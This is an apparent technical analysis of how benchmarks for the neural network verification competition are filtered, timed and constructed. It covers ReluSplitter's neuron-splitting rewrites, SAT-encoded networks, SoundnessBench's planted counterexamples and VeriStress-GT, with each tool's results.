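Sampling by band makes it possible to correct for the benchmark's mix of bands. If *w* is a band's share of all 60,000 properties and *s* is the share of its sampled instances that a tool solves, the estimated share of the full set that the tool solves is the sum of *w* × *s* over the four bands. The timeouts make up 30% of the benchmark but would have a weight of only 5% in this estimate.

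The individual results suggest that an instance on which one tool times out is not always hard for others. The results list the instances in groups of ten, and the running times suggest that the last three in each group are the ones that timed out during the selection. If so, tools solved three of these 18 instances in the competition, all by finding counterexamples, and Vibecheck found each counterexample in less than ten seconds. During the selection, α,β-CROWN had also solved six instances in the 100-to-1,000-second band that no tool solved in the competition, probably because the competition's time limit was shorter, at six minutes on average.

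### How a filter can favour one tool

Filtering out easy instances with a single verifier skews the comparison against that verifier. Suppose tools A and B each quickly solve 60 of 100 candidates, 40 of which are the same, so the tools do equally well on the full set. If the proposer removes everything that A solves quickly, B can quickly solve 20 of the remaining 40 instances and A can quickly solve none.

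Removing everything that either tool solves avoids this bias, but it can still favour a third tool. This may have happened with MNIST_GDVB, which excluded everything that α,β-CROWN had solved quickly. VeriStable solved 48 of the remaining instances and α,β-CROWN solved 40. On the other four benchmarks in the study by Duong and colleagues, VeriStable solved 528 of 529 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 525. The filter may account for some of the larger gap on MNIST_GDVB. It can't fully explain VeriStable's success, because the filter used neither VeriStable nor NeuralSAT, and NeuralSAT solved only four instances.

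A filter that runs a verifier with unsuitable settings will also keep instances that the same verifier could easily solve with better ones. Duong and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN did poorly on MNIST_GDVB with its default configuration, so they used the one its developers had written for MNIST_FC, an older digit benchmark.

A milder rule removes only the instances that every reference tool solves. In the example, that removes the 40 shared instances and leaves 60, of which A and B each solve 20. The benchmark remains easier than it would be under a stricter filter, but the difference between the reference tools stays the same because each removed instance counted equally for all of them.

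Knowing which tool the bias favors also helps in interpreting a result. Kaulen chose the instances of Challenging Certified Training using only α,β-CROWN and deliberately included many on which it had timed out. This put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, so its first place on this benchmark is more convincing than a narrow win on a benchmark filtered with a rival tool.

Teams can also influence the comparison through the benchmarks they propose. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 regular track, including vit, cifar100 and tinyimagenet. By filtering these with CROWN, the team gave up easy points for its own tool. But a team is likely to propose networks that its verifier can process, and the filter doesn't remove that advantage.

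### New benchmarks solved at once

A new benchmark can be saturated from the start, as monotonic_acasxu was in 2026, when four tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties. On smart_turn_multimodal, also new that year, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each found all 50 counterexamples.

α,β-CROWN solved all 245 instances in the extended track, which contained four new benchmarks and two older ones. A future version therefore can't solve a larger share of any of the six.

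The competition rules that Ladner and colleagues describe set no minimum difficulty for benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and a single vote is enough for the extended track. In 2026, every proposed benchmark received at least one vote.

An easy new benchmark can still help show which tools can handle a new kind of property. monotonic_acasxu did this, since it was available only in version 2.0 of the property format and just five tools had results on it. But its results don't rank those tools. A trial run with one or two existing verifiers before the vote would probably have revealed this, and the proposers could then have added properties that hold. isomorphic_acasxu has the same number of instances and the same total time, but 46 of its properties hold, and it separated the tools clearly.

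### How long each instance should run

Under the six-hour rule, a longer time limit means fewer instances. The table shows how many instances fit at different limits, along with a 2026 benchmark close to each. The standard errors are again for a tool that solves 80% of the instances that could be drawn.

| Limit per instance | Instances in six hours | Standard error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 1,080 | 1.2 points | safeNLP |
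| 100 s | 216 | 2.7 points | cifar100 |
| 480 s | 45 | 6.0 points | Traffic signs |
| 1,200 s | 18 | 9.4 points | vggnet16 |
| 3,600 s | 6 | 16.3 points | collins_aerospace |

Quadrupling the time limit leaves room for only a quarter as many instances, which doubles the standard error. With six instances, one lucky draw can change a tool's solved share by 17 percentage points. But short limits exclude the instances that only a long search can solve. α,β-CROWN needed 518 seconds for one of its proofs on Challenging Certified Training. If every instance there had a limit of 1,000 seconds, as in Kaulen's selection runs, only 21 would fit into six hours.

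The rules allow a different time limit for each instance, so a proposer can give more time to the hard ones. Running times from a trial help to decide where extra time is useful. On cifar100, where the limit was 100 seconds, Vibecheck needed more than 45 seconds for only about three of the 158 instances it solved, while NeuralSAT needed more than 60 seconds for over 20 of its 137. A 60-second limit would therefore have reduced the number of instances solved by NeuralSAT far more than the number solved by Vibecheck, and a longer limit would probably have helped NeuralSAT more.

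The CORA benchmark's proposers chose short time limits, arguing that verifying a single instance can take days, which is often hard to justify in practice. At 30 seconds each, their 180 instances take at most an hour and a half of the six hours allowed, so the limit could have been 120 seconds.

The short limit did little to separate the leading tools, because 127 of the 152 instances they solved have counterexamples, and a simple attack finds nearly all of these within the limit. A proposer who wants to compare speed needs instances whose running times are spread around the limit, or a scoring rule that rewards faster answers.

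Basing time limits on earlier results, as Li and Nguyen did for relusplitter, avoids reserving minutes for problems that tools solve in seconds. On ACAS Xu, 30 seconds is enough for the three leading tools, and that limit would have freed almost four and a half of the benchmark's six hours for other instances.

Time limits based on fast tools can cut off slower ones that would have succeeded. With a limit of 30 seconds per instance, nnenum would have lost at least six of its ACAS Xu proofs. It is therefore better to base limits on the running times of several tools than on the winner's alone.

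A suitable time limit also depends on the computer. Duong and colleagues wanted to rerun benchmarks from the 2022 competition, where limits ranged from 30 seconds to more than 20 minutes and teams used several types of machine. They tried different limits on their own hardware and chose 900 seconds per instance, because the established verifiers then scored about as well as they had in the competition.

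## How to make old instances harder without changing the answer

A proposer can rewrite the network of an instance that verifiers already solve instead of looking for a new problem. ReluSplitter, a program that Li and Nguyen describe in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025), does this automatically by replacing stable neurons with small groups of neurons that compute the same function but include unstable ones. The correct answer stays the same because the network's function and the property don't change, but a verifier has more neurons to approximate or split.

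Earlier generators such as GDVB train new networks, which takes training data and computing time, and often nobody knows the correct answers for the resulting instances. ReluSplitter instead calculates the new weights from a formula, which took less than five seconds per instance in Li and Nguyen's experiments.

### Splitting one neuron

Suppose the input *z* of a ReLU neuron ranges from 2 to 6. It is always positive, so the neuron is stable and simply outputs *z*. But *z* can also be written as

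*z* = 4 + ReLU(*z* − 4) − ReLU(4 − *z*)

The inputs of the two new neurons both range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable.

For a linear lower bound on *z*, a verifier now needs a lower line for the first neuron, such as 0.5(*z* − 4), and the upper line for the second, which is 3 − 0.5*z*. Together they give

4 + 0.5(*z* − 4) − (3 − 0.5*z*) = *z* − 1

The lower bound has dropped from *z* to *z* − 1, although the function is the same. Changing the slope of the lower line doesn't fully restore the bound. Slope 0 gives 0.5*z* + 1, which is exact at *z* = 2, and slope 1 gives 1.5*z* − 3, which is exact at *z* = 6. At *z* = 4, however, every slope gives 3 instead of 4.

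Whether this matters depends on the property. If the property only requires *z* to be at least 2, slope 0 still proves it. But suppose another neuron also outputs *z*, and the property requires the difference between the two outputs to be at least −0.5. The difference is always 0, and the original linear bounds prove this. After the rewriting, the best linear bound on the difference is −1, so the verifier has to split at *z* = 4.

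Li and Nguyen's construction is more general than this identity. It has a splitting point τ, a positive scaling factor *p* and a negative scaling factor *q*, and it replaces the neuron with three others:

*a* = ReLU(*p*(*z* − τ))

*b* = ReLU(*q*(*z* − τ))

output = ReLU(*a*/*p* + *b*/*q* + τ)

The example uses τ = 4, *p* = 1 and *q* = −1, without the outer ReLU. With *p* = 2 and *q* = −3 instead, *z* = 5 gives *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, and the output is 2/2 + 0 + 4 = 5.

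Scaling alone doesn't loosen the linear bounds, because multiplying a line by *p* and then dividing it by *p* gives the same line. Li and Nguyen say scaling can make some other kinds of approximation less accurate. ReluSplitter currently picks the scaling factors at random from a range that avoids large rounding errors.

### Why the answer stays the same

The proof looks at where *z* lies relative to τ:

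- If *z* is above τ, only *a* is positive. Then *a*/*p* = *z* − τ, and adding τ gives *z*.
- If *z* is below τ, only *b* is positive, because *q* is negative. Then *b*/*q* = *z* − τ, and adding τ again gives *z*.
- If *z* equals τ, both are zero and the sum is τ, which is *z*.

*a* and *b* can't both be positive, because their inputs have opposite signs. The outer ReLU therefore always receives *z* and gives the same output as the original neuron, so the rewritten network violates the property on exactly the same inputs as the original.

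The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding could still change the answer in borderline cases. In Li and Nguyen's experiments, no verifier gave opposite answers on an original instance and its rewritten version.

The three new neurons occupy two layers, so each neuron that ReluSplitter does not split needs an extra neuron to pass its output on. If a layer has 256 neurons and ReluSplitter splits 100 of them, the result is a layer of 356 neurons followed by one of 256. The network gets only one layer deeper, however many neurons ReluSplitter splits in that layer.

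Each split neuron adds two unstable ones, *a* and *b*. In Li and Nguyen's small example, this raises the number of unstable neurons from two to four and their count of possible cases from 4 to 16. But *a* and *b* are never both on, and they are both off only when *z* is exactly τ, so apart from that boundary at most 8 of the 16 cases can occur. A verifier that uses this fact needs to branch only once per pair, though 20 pairs could still produce about a million cases.

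### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of an image. ReluSplitter can't split a single position, so it replaces the whole filter with two scaled and shifted copies. A third filter, which takes input from one position at a time, combines their outputs. The earlier proof applies at each position.

All positions share one splitting point but have different ranges, so one point may not make every position unstable. Suppose *z* ranges from 1 to 3 at one position, from 2 to 5 at another and from 4 to 6 at a third. A splitting point of 2.5 makes the first two unstable and 4.5 makes the last two unstable, but no value works for all three. ReluSplitter picks a value that falls inside as many ranges as possible.

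### Which neurons to split, and where

By default, ReluSplitter splits neurons that are always active over the input set. Li and Nguyen say these neurons usually matter more to the property than neurons that always output zero, yet a verifier never has to branch on them. In convolutional layers, ReluSplitter picks filters with at least one stable position. Users can choose other neurons, including ones that are already unstable.

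ReluSplitter finds the stable neurons by bounding their inputs with auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN also uses. If these bounds are too wide, the splitting point may lie outside the range that *z* can take. The new neurons would then look unstable but actually be stable, and a verifier's tighter bounds would show this. Li and Nguyen split only the first ReLU layer in their experiments. If each network input has its own independent range, even simple interval bounds are exact there, so this problem shouldn't arise.

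For fully connected layers, ReluSplitter picks τ at random within the neuron's range. This isn't the hardest choice for a verifier that uses linear bounds. If the range has width *W* and τ lies a distance *d* above its lower end, the lower bound at τ is too low by

*d*(*W* − *d*)/*W*

This is largest in the middle of the range, where it equals *W*/4, or 1 in the example above. If τ is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, the average is *W*/6, a third less, so always splitting in the middle would loosen the bounds more than splitting at random does on average. Li and Nguyen expect that better rules for choosing neurons and splitting points would produce harder instances.

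### How much slower the verifiers became

Li and Nguyen tested ReluSplitter on 350 instances from four competition benchmarks. They chose easy instances, which verifiers could solve within 60 seconds for ACAS Xu and 120 seconds for the other benchmarks. The set included 156 instances from ACAS Xu, 41 from the handwritten-digit benchmark MNIST_FC, 86 from OVAL21, and 67 from SRI_ResNet, which contains colour-image classifiers with connections that skip layers.

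A rewritten network is also larger, which could slow a verifier down by itself. Li and Nguyen therefore made a second copy of each instance, the same size as the rewritten one but with no new unstable neurons. For example, one can replace an active neuron's *z* with ReLU(0.3*z*) + ReLU(0.7*z*). Both copies had three times the original time limit. They ran everything five times with different random seeds and used the median time.

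The table shows how long each verifier took on the copies relative to the original, so 2.00 means twice as long. Li and Nguyen left Marabou and nnenum out of the two convolutional benchmarks because these tools often time out on such networks.

| Benchmark | Verifier | Same-size copy, average | ReluSplitter copy, median | ReluSplitter copy, average | ReluSplitter copy, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
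| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.46 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 1.25 | 1.42 | 2.84 | 56.59 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuralSAT | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.85 | 6.72 |
| ACAS Xu | nnenum | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.41 | 4.91 |
| MNIST_FC | α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 1.10 | 12.61 | 149.78 |
| MNIST_FC | Marabou | 0.77 | 1.72 | 6.59 | 20.04 |
| MNIST_FC | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 1.29 | 6.39 | 66.16 |
| MNIST_FC | nnenum | 1.58 | 4.73 | 7.49 | 54.66 |
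| OVAL21 | α,β-CROWN | 1.12 | 1.87 | 2.99 | 26.16 |
| OVAL21 | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 2.63 | 9.83 | 45.52 |
| SRI_ResNet | α,β-CROWN | 4.05 | 1.06 | 7.23 | 186.23 |
| SRI_ResNet | NeuralSAT | 1.07 | 1.88 | 4.94 | 79.40 |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a few instances became extremely slow while many hardly changed. On MNIST_FC, α,β-CROWN took 12.6 times as long on average, but at most 10% longer on half of the instances. Li and Nguyen explain that many of the originals were trivial, so most of the running time went into starting up and loading files. For originals that were already slow, the time limit caps the slowdown that can be measured. If an original took 100 of its 120 seconds, the measured factor can be at most 3.6, because the run on the copy stops at 360 seconds.

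ReluSplitter barely changed α,β-CROWN's running times on ACAS Xu, probably because a verifier can split these networks' five inputs instead of their neurons. As the input ranges get narrower, most of the new neurons in the first layer become stable. The method therefore had the least effect on the most thoroughly solved benchmark, at least for the leading tool.

The results on MNIST_FC are more encouraging. All four verifiers solved all 41 originals. On the ReluSplitter copies, NeuralSAT still solved everything, while nnenum timed out on 1 instance, α,β-CROWN on 3 and Marabou on 13, so at least 13 of the 41 copies now separate the verifiers. On OVAL21, NeuralSAT timed out on many copies that α,β-CROWN solved. This is some evidence that the method doesn't favour NeuralSAT, which Nguyen also helped develop.

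Some copies became much harder to solve rather than just slower. Across OVAL21 and SRI_ResNet, α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT had timed out on 55 copies. When Li and Nguyen reran these with a 20-minute limit, only 7 were solved. They describe this limit as ten times longer, which is relative to the 120 seconds allowed for the originals. The copies had already been given 360 seconds, so their new limit was only about 3.3 times longer.

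The same-size copies show that instability doesn't explain every difference in performance. On SRI_ResNet, α,β-CROWN took four times as long on average on the same-size copies, and it timed out on some of them even though it quickly solved both the originals and the ReluSplitter copies. Marabou was faster on the same-size copies of MNIST_FC than on the originals. nnenum crashed on some ReluSplitter copies but not on the other two versions, which suggests a bug. Without the same-size copies, one could easily have attributed some of these effects to extra unstable neurons.

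### The competition benchmark

Li and Nguyen's relusplitter benchmark was in the competition's extended track in 2025, according to the NNV team's entry in the report by Kaulen and colleagues. It was in the regular track in 2026. Its original instances come from ACAS Xu, MNIST_FC, OVAL21 and CIFAR biasfield. The table divides each tool's 2026 results, published by Ladner and colleagues, into proofs and counterexamples.

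| Tool | Proofs (of 96) | Counterexamples (of 24) | Solved (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Vibecheck | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| NeuralSAT | 84 | 24 | 108 |
| ACT | 90 | 18 | 108 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 24 | 94 |
| Bright | 58 | 24 | 82 |
| NNV | 51 | 6 | 57 |
| SuperSimple | 28 | 24 | 52 |
| n2v | 9 | 24 | 33 |

The simple attack in SuperSimple still found all 24 counterexamples after the rewriting. This makes sense because the attack follows the network's gradients, which the new neurons don't change except where *z* is exactly τ. ReluSplitter therefore makes proofs harder but not counterexample search, so a proposer who wants to distinguish the leading tools should start from properties that hold.

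These totals include both originals and copies. The benchmark has 120 instances, 20 property files and 104 networks, which suggests 20 originals with five harder copies each. The copies would account for 100 of the networks and the originals for the other four. The 96 proofs and 24 counterexamples are consistent with this design, since both numbers are multiples of six. The six-hour total would then work out to about 68 seconds for each original and 203 for each copy.

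If so, the difference between the leaders and NeuralSAT may have little to do with the harder copies. NeuralSAT missed 12 proofs, which could be two complete groups of six, each an original and its five copies. ACT missed six proofs and six counterexamples, which could also be two complete groups. A tool that misses a whole group may have trouble with that network or property. PyRAT, however, found 70 proofs, which isn't a multiple of six, so it must have solved some versions of a property and missed others. Comparing each original with its copies in the result files could settle this.

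The harder copies also didn't always force a verifier to branch. Under the same design, only 16 of the originals have properties that hold, but SuperSimple completed 28 proofs without branching, so at least 12 of those proofs were on harder copies.

### Is the difficulty artificial?

ReluSplitter adds unstable neurons, which are a real source of difficulty, to networks that people had already used as test problems. But it does this by replacing one neuron with three that do the same thing, which nobody designing a network for practical use would do. The new neurons also come in pairs with exactly opposite inputs, which is unusual in trained networks. A tool might therefore do well on these instances without being better at verifying ordinary networks.

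Comparing rankings is one way to check whether the added difficulty is realistic. ACT and NeuralSAT tied on relusplitter in 2026, but NeuralSAT solved almost three times as many instances as ACT on cifar100. A good result on relusplitter therefore shouldn't replace results on networks that are hard without rewriting. The comparison doesn't prove that the added difficulty is unrealistic, because the networks and time limits differ.

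### Could a verifier undo the rewriting?

A verifier could look for the pairs before it starts. The weights and bias of *b* are those of *a* multiplied by the negative number *q*/*p*. If the verifier scales every neuron's weights and bias to the same overall length, the two neurons in a pair become opposites, apart from rounding. It can then check that the next layer combines them in the right proportions and replace them with the original neuron. Random scaling factors and shuffling the neurons don't prevent this.

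Li and Nguyen didn't test their instances against a step that removes the redundant neurons. Since the generator is public, a competition team could write one, and its tool would face problems nearly as easy as the originals. Removing redundant neurons is arguably a legitimate skill for a verifier, but the benchmark would no longer measure how well a tool copes with unstable neurons, as its proposers intended. Organisers could look for signs of this by comparing running times. If a tool that splits on neurons takes the same time on every original and its copies, it may have removed the pairs.

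More varied rewriting would be harder to reverse. For example, a generator could use several splitting points per neuron or spread the recombination over more layers. But a preprocessing step could be adapted to recognise each new pattern, so this would probably only delay the problem.

### Only one kind of difficulty

ReluSplitter changes how many neurons are unstable but keeps the inputs, property and function the same, so it doesn't test whether a verifier can handle other activation functions or counterexamples that are hard to find. Li and Nguyen want to extend it to variants of ReLU and to smooth functions such as the sigmoid. Even then, it would cover fewer kinds of difficulty than generators that construct a problem from scratch.

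Changing only one property of an instance helps explain why a tool fails. If a tool solves the original and the same-size copy but times out on the ReluSplitter copy, the extra unstable neurons are the most likely reason. Unrelated benchmarks rarely allow such a clear conclusion because their networks differ in many ways at once.

### What if the original answer is unknown or wrong?

Li and Nguyen guarantee that a copy has the same correct answer as its original, but they don't establish what that answer is. *SoundnessBench* points out that hard instances typically lack a known answer, so their copies do too. If everyone has wrongly accepted "holds" for the original, the answer carried over to the copy will also be wrong.

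This is less of a problem for the instances that ReluSplitter is meant for, because verifiers have already solved the originals. A counterexample to the original is easy to check and also works for the copy. A "holds" answer is only as reliable as the verifiers that gave it. In Li and Nguyen's experiments, four tools gave the same answers for MNIST_FC. For OVAL21 and SRI_ResNet, Li and Nguyen used only α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which both compute bounds with auto_LiRPA, so a bug in that library could make both tools' answers wrong.

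The copies can also expose errors when nobody knows the correct answer. If a verifier returns "holds" for the original and "violated" for a copy, at least one answer is wrong, except in borderline cases caused by rounding. But a verifier that makes the same mistake on every version would pass this check, so detecting that kind of error requires instances with independently known answers.

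## How to build instances whose answer is known in advance

As Ladner and colleagues note, the organisers generally don't know the correct answer to an instance, so a false "holds" passes if no tool finds a counterexample. This rarely matters on an easy benchmark. Several tools with different methods reach the same answer, and a simple attack finds most of the counterexamples, so a tool that makes a mistake stands out. Making a benchmark harder weakens this check. Once the proposer has removed the properties that attacks falsify or several tools prove, the benchmark contains more properties that only one tool claims to prove, and such a claim can result from either a breakthrough or a bug.

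*SoundnessBench* recounts that in 2023 the verifier Marabou reported every instance of the vit benchmark as proved, and no participant found a counterexample. Marabou's answers later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. ACT's 2026 result on vit is unconfirmed and could also be due to a bug.

A proposer can avoid this problem by choosing the answer first and then building the network to fit it. The table lists four sources of such instances.

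| Source | Known answers | Why the answer is known |
|---|---|---|
| SAT ReLU | Holds and violated | The network encodes a logical formula |
| SoundnessBench | Violated, for about half of the instances | The proposers planted a counterexample |
| VeriStress-GT | Mostly holds | A proof or an exact calculation |
| NeuroCodeBench 2.0 | Holds and violated | Construction, exhaustive testing or a counterexample |

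### Logical formulas as networks

A Boolean formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true or false to its variables makes it true. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn a formula into a ReLU network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Take the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂)", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each bracket is a clause, and each clause gets one neuron that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true:

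*A*₁ = ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*A*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

The network's first output is *y*₁ = 1 − *A*₁ − *A*₂, which equals 1 for true-or-false inputs only if both clauses are true.

The inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, so the network also has to detect values other than 0 and 1. For each variable it computes *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1), which is 0 at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 and positive strictly between them. The second output, *y*₂, is the sum of these terms over all variables. The property is that no input gives both *y*₁ = 1 and *y*₂ = 0.

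Setting *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1 makes the formula true. Both clause neurons then output 0, so *y*₁ = 1 and *y*₂ = 0, which violates the property. The network has six hidden neurons, two for the clauses and four for the variables. In general, a formula with *c* clauses and *v* variables needs *c* + 2*v* hidden neurons.

If we add the clauses "(x₁ or not x₂)" and "(not x₁ or not x₂)", whose neurons are ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁) and ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), no assignment makes all four clauses true. For each of the four assignments, exactly one clause neuron outputs 1, so *y*₁ = 0 and the property holds.

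The second output is essential because at *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 0.5, all four clause neurons output 0 and *y*₁ is 1, so only *y*₂ = 1 stops this point from being a counterexample. Manino and colleagues found that an earlier published construction used a test that every value between 0 and 1 passes. A flaw like this makes the constructed answer unreliable, and a proposer who relied on that test would have labelled this instance "holds" when the property was violated.

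Rounding is not a concern with the corrected version. *y*₂ is the total distance of the inputs from their nearest whole values. If the formula is unsatisfiable, at least one clause neuron outputs 1 at those whole values, and moving the inputs by a total of *y*₂ lowers that output by at most *y*₂. So *y*₁ cannot exceed *y*₂, and no input comes close to *y*₁ = 1 and *y*₂ = 0.

To generate a satisfiable formula, Manino and colleagues pick an assignment and add random clauses that agree with it. For an unsatisfiable one, they start from "x₁ and not x₁" and repeatedly replace a clause with two longer copies, one ending in "or xₖ" and the other in "or not xₖ". Both copies can be true only if the original clause is true, so the formula stays unsatisfiable. Two such replacements produce the four-clause example above.

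A benchmark with known answers can still be easy. In the 2026 competition, four tools solved all 100 instances of the SAT ReLU benchmark, and even SuperSimple solved 65. The way the formulas are generated may partly explain this. A verifier that splits on the variables in the order of the replacements needs only one case per clause. The largest formulas that Manino and colleagues generated have 144 variables and 864 clauses, so 864 cases are enough, compared with 2¹⁴⁴ possible assignments. If the competition's formulas come from the same procedure, unsatisfiable formulas without such short proofs would make the benchmark harder and keep its answers certain.

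### Networks with hidden counterexamples

SoundnessBench tests whether a verifier's proofs can be trusted. Its instances contain deliberately planted counterexamples that the usual attacks miss, so any verifier that returns "holds" on such an instance has a bug.

The developers generate random inputs with 10, 25 or 75 values and randomly assign each to one of two classes. For half of the inputs, they choose a random point near the edge of the allowed perturbation for the network to misclassify. They then train the network with a two-part loss.

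For each planted point, the first part of the loss is

max(0, correct class's score − wrong class's score + 0.01)

If the correct class scores 2.00 and the wrong class scores 1.50, the loss is 0.51, and training raises the wrong class's score relative to the correct class's. Once the wrong class leads by 0.01, the loss is zero and stops widening the lead. The usual classification loss would keep widening it, which would make the counterexample easier for an attack to find.

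The second part is adversarial training, in which PGD searches around every original input for misclassified points and the network learns to classify them correctly. This conflicts with the first goal. The developers found that correcting the newest points often undid earlier corrections, so they train on the perturbations from the latest 300 passes over the data.

In tests on four versions of a small convolutional network, removing either technique sharply reduced the number of hidden counterexamples. Training on only the newest perturbations produced none, and training without the 0.01 margin produced at most 1.2 out of ten on average, compared with roughly 6 to 10 for the full method.

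After training, the developers attacked each network much harder, using PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps and AutoAttack, a collection of other attacks. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 survived, spread over 26 networks. On the two networks where the developers measured this distance, a planted point was on average less than 0.001 from a point the network classifies correctly. The perturbations go up to 0.2 or 0.5, so an attack has to find a very small region within a much larger one.

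### The bugs that SoundnessBench exposed

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each window of values with its mean. Both tools use the auto_LiRPA library, which assumed that the window always moves by its own width. In a row of five values, a window of width three that moves one step at a time produces three overlapping averages, but the library's assumption leaves only one. In the configuration that splits on neurons, each tool "proved" all ten instances with hidden counterexamples in two of the pooling networks. Comparing the two tools would have revealed nothing, because they made the same mistake. The library's developers have since fixed it.

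The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly claimed to prove all ten instances on a network with tanh activations and 19 of 20 on two small vision transformers. That fits the earlier suspicion about its perfect result on vit. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it works with the Gurobi optimiser, but they haven't found the exact cause. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, though neither supports the transformers.

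A verifier with a bug can still get a clean result. The developers also put artificial bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested them on four networks. In one experiment, the modified verifier shrank its input and intermediate bounds by a fixed fraction, which makes its proofs invalid. It falsely proved an instance only when that fraction was at least 26%, and on one network about half. In another experiment, it discarded some of its new cases unexamined, and it produced a false proof only when it discarded at least 38% of them. Milder versions of these bugs would have gone undetected, probably because these networks are hard enough that the verifier would run out of time before completing a false proof.

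The answers are known only for the planted instances. The other half have no planted counterexample, and attacks have found none, but nobody has proved that these properties hold. The developers included them so that teams couldn't assume that every instance was violated.

The competition's 2025 version lacked this protection. Kaulen and colleagues state in its description that all instances are violated. A team could therefore have avoided the penalties for false proofs by setting its tool never to answer "holds" on this benchmark. The 2026 description says only that some of the properties contain hard-to-find counterexamples.

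In 2026, α,β-CROWN received one penalty, even though its own team had proposed the benchmark. NeuralSAT received eight and lost 1,200 points, more than the maximum of 520 it could have earned on its other 52 instances.

SuperSimple solved 11 of the 60 instances, compared with 59 for α,β-CROWN and 53 for Vibecheck. If most of the 2026 instances are violated, the two leading tools now find many counterexamples that simple PGD misses. That is progress in counterexample search, but once a tool finds the planted counterexample, the instance no longer tests the tool's ability to prove properties. The developers recommend checking the planted counterexamples against every new attack and retraining the networks when an attack succeeds.

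### Networks built around a proof

SoundnessBench is a weak test of how well a tool proves true properties. VeriStress-GT, a generator introduced in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, provides instances that test this ability. Its nine recipes, called constructors, produce networks designed to be robust, with settings that make the proof harder to find.

One constructor uses mutually exclusive activation patterns, or MEAP. In its simplest form there is one input *x* between −1 and 1, and two neurons receive

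*z*₁ = *x* + 0.1 and *z*₂ = −*x* + 0.1

*z*₁ and *z*₂ both range from −0.9 to 1.1, so both neurons are unstable. But *z*₁ + *z*₂ is always 0.2, so the larger of the two is at least 0.1. The constructor builds many such pairs, each using a different direction in the input space, and takes the larger output of each pair as that pair's score. The correct class's score is the smallest pair score and every other class's score is 0, so the correct class always leads by at least 0.1.

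A verifier that treats the neurons separately allows both to output 0, which never happens. Linear bounds with optimised slopes can still prove 0.1 for a single pair. They fail when the network takes the minimum of two pair scores, *r* and *s*, which it computes as *r* − ReLU(*r* − *s*). If both scores range from 0.1 to 1.1, their difference ranges from −1 to 1, and the upper line for this ReLU is 0.5(*r* − *s*) + 0.5. The lower bound on the minimum becomes

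*r* − 0.5(*r* − *s*) − 0.5 = 0.5*r* + 0.5*s* − 0.5

At *r* = *s* = 0.1 this is −0.4, although the true minimum is 0.1. Splitting on which score is larger fixes the problem for two pairs. The largest networks in the experiments have 128 pairs and need 127 comparisons.

Another way to build such instances is to calculate exactly how far an input can move before the network's answer changes. This method uses mixed-integer linear programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, so the program describes the network without approximation. If the solver finds that another class's score first equals the original class's score at a distance of *r*\*, the property holds for ε = 0.999*r*\* and is violated for any ε slightly above *r*\*.

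These answers depend on the solver, which also works with finite precision. A small numerical error in the solver could affect them when the developers go as close as 99.99% of *r*\*. The method is limited to small networks because solving the program is itself complete verification.

The contractive constructor makes every convolutional layer shrink differences between inputs. Suppose two inputs differ by at most 0.02 and each of ten layers multiplies the largest difference by at most 0.8. After ten layers, the difference is at most

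0.02 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0021

If the absolute weights of the final layer add up to 1, the correct class's score also changes by at most 0.0021. A constant lead of 0.01 therefore keeps that class ahead.

All five verifiers in the experiments solved all 50 of these instances. This is probably because ordinary interval bounds shrink by the same factor at every layer, so a verifier can reproduce the whole proof without splitting. Adding layers makes the network bigger but doesn't make the proof any harder. To challenge verifiers, a constructor needs a proof that uses something their bounds don't capture, as MEAP does.

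### How five verifiers performed

The developers ran 225 instances with a limit of 600 seconds each on a server with 32 CPU cores. They also ran two older benchmarks of trained networks, MNIST_FC and OVAL21, with a limit of 360 seconds. The table shows how many instances each tool solved.

| Constructor or benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
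| MEAP | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Exact radius | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
| Convex functions, worst case at a corner | 22 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| Paired convolutional channels | 46 | 36 | 35 | 36 | 34 | 31 |
| Constant over the input set | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Contractive convolutions | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Linear attention | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax attention | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
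| Polynomial networks | 22 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST_FC (trained) | 90 | 41 | 35 | 47 | 38 | 37 |
| OVAL21 (trained) | 30 | 15 | 18 | 8 | 20 | 3 |

Across the nine constructors, α,β-CROWN solved 193 instances, NeuralSAT 188, PyRAT 160 and Marabou 122. The rows for nnenum add up to 105, but the developers' summary gives 102.

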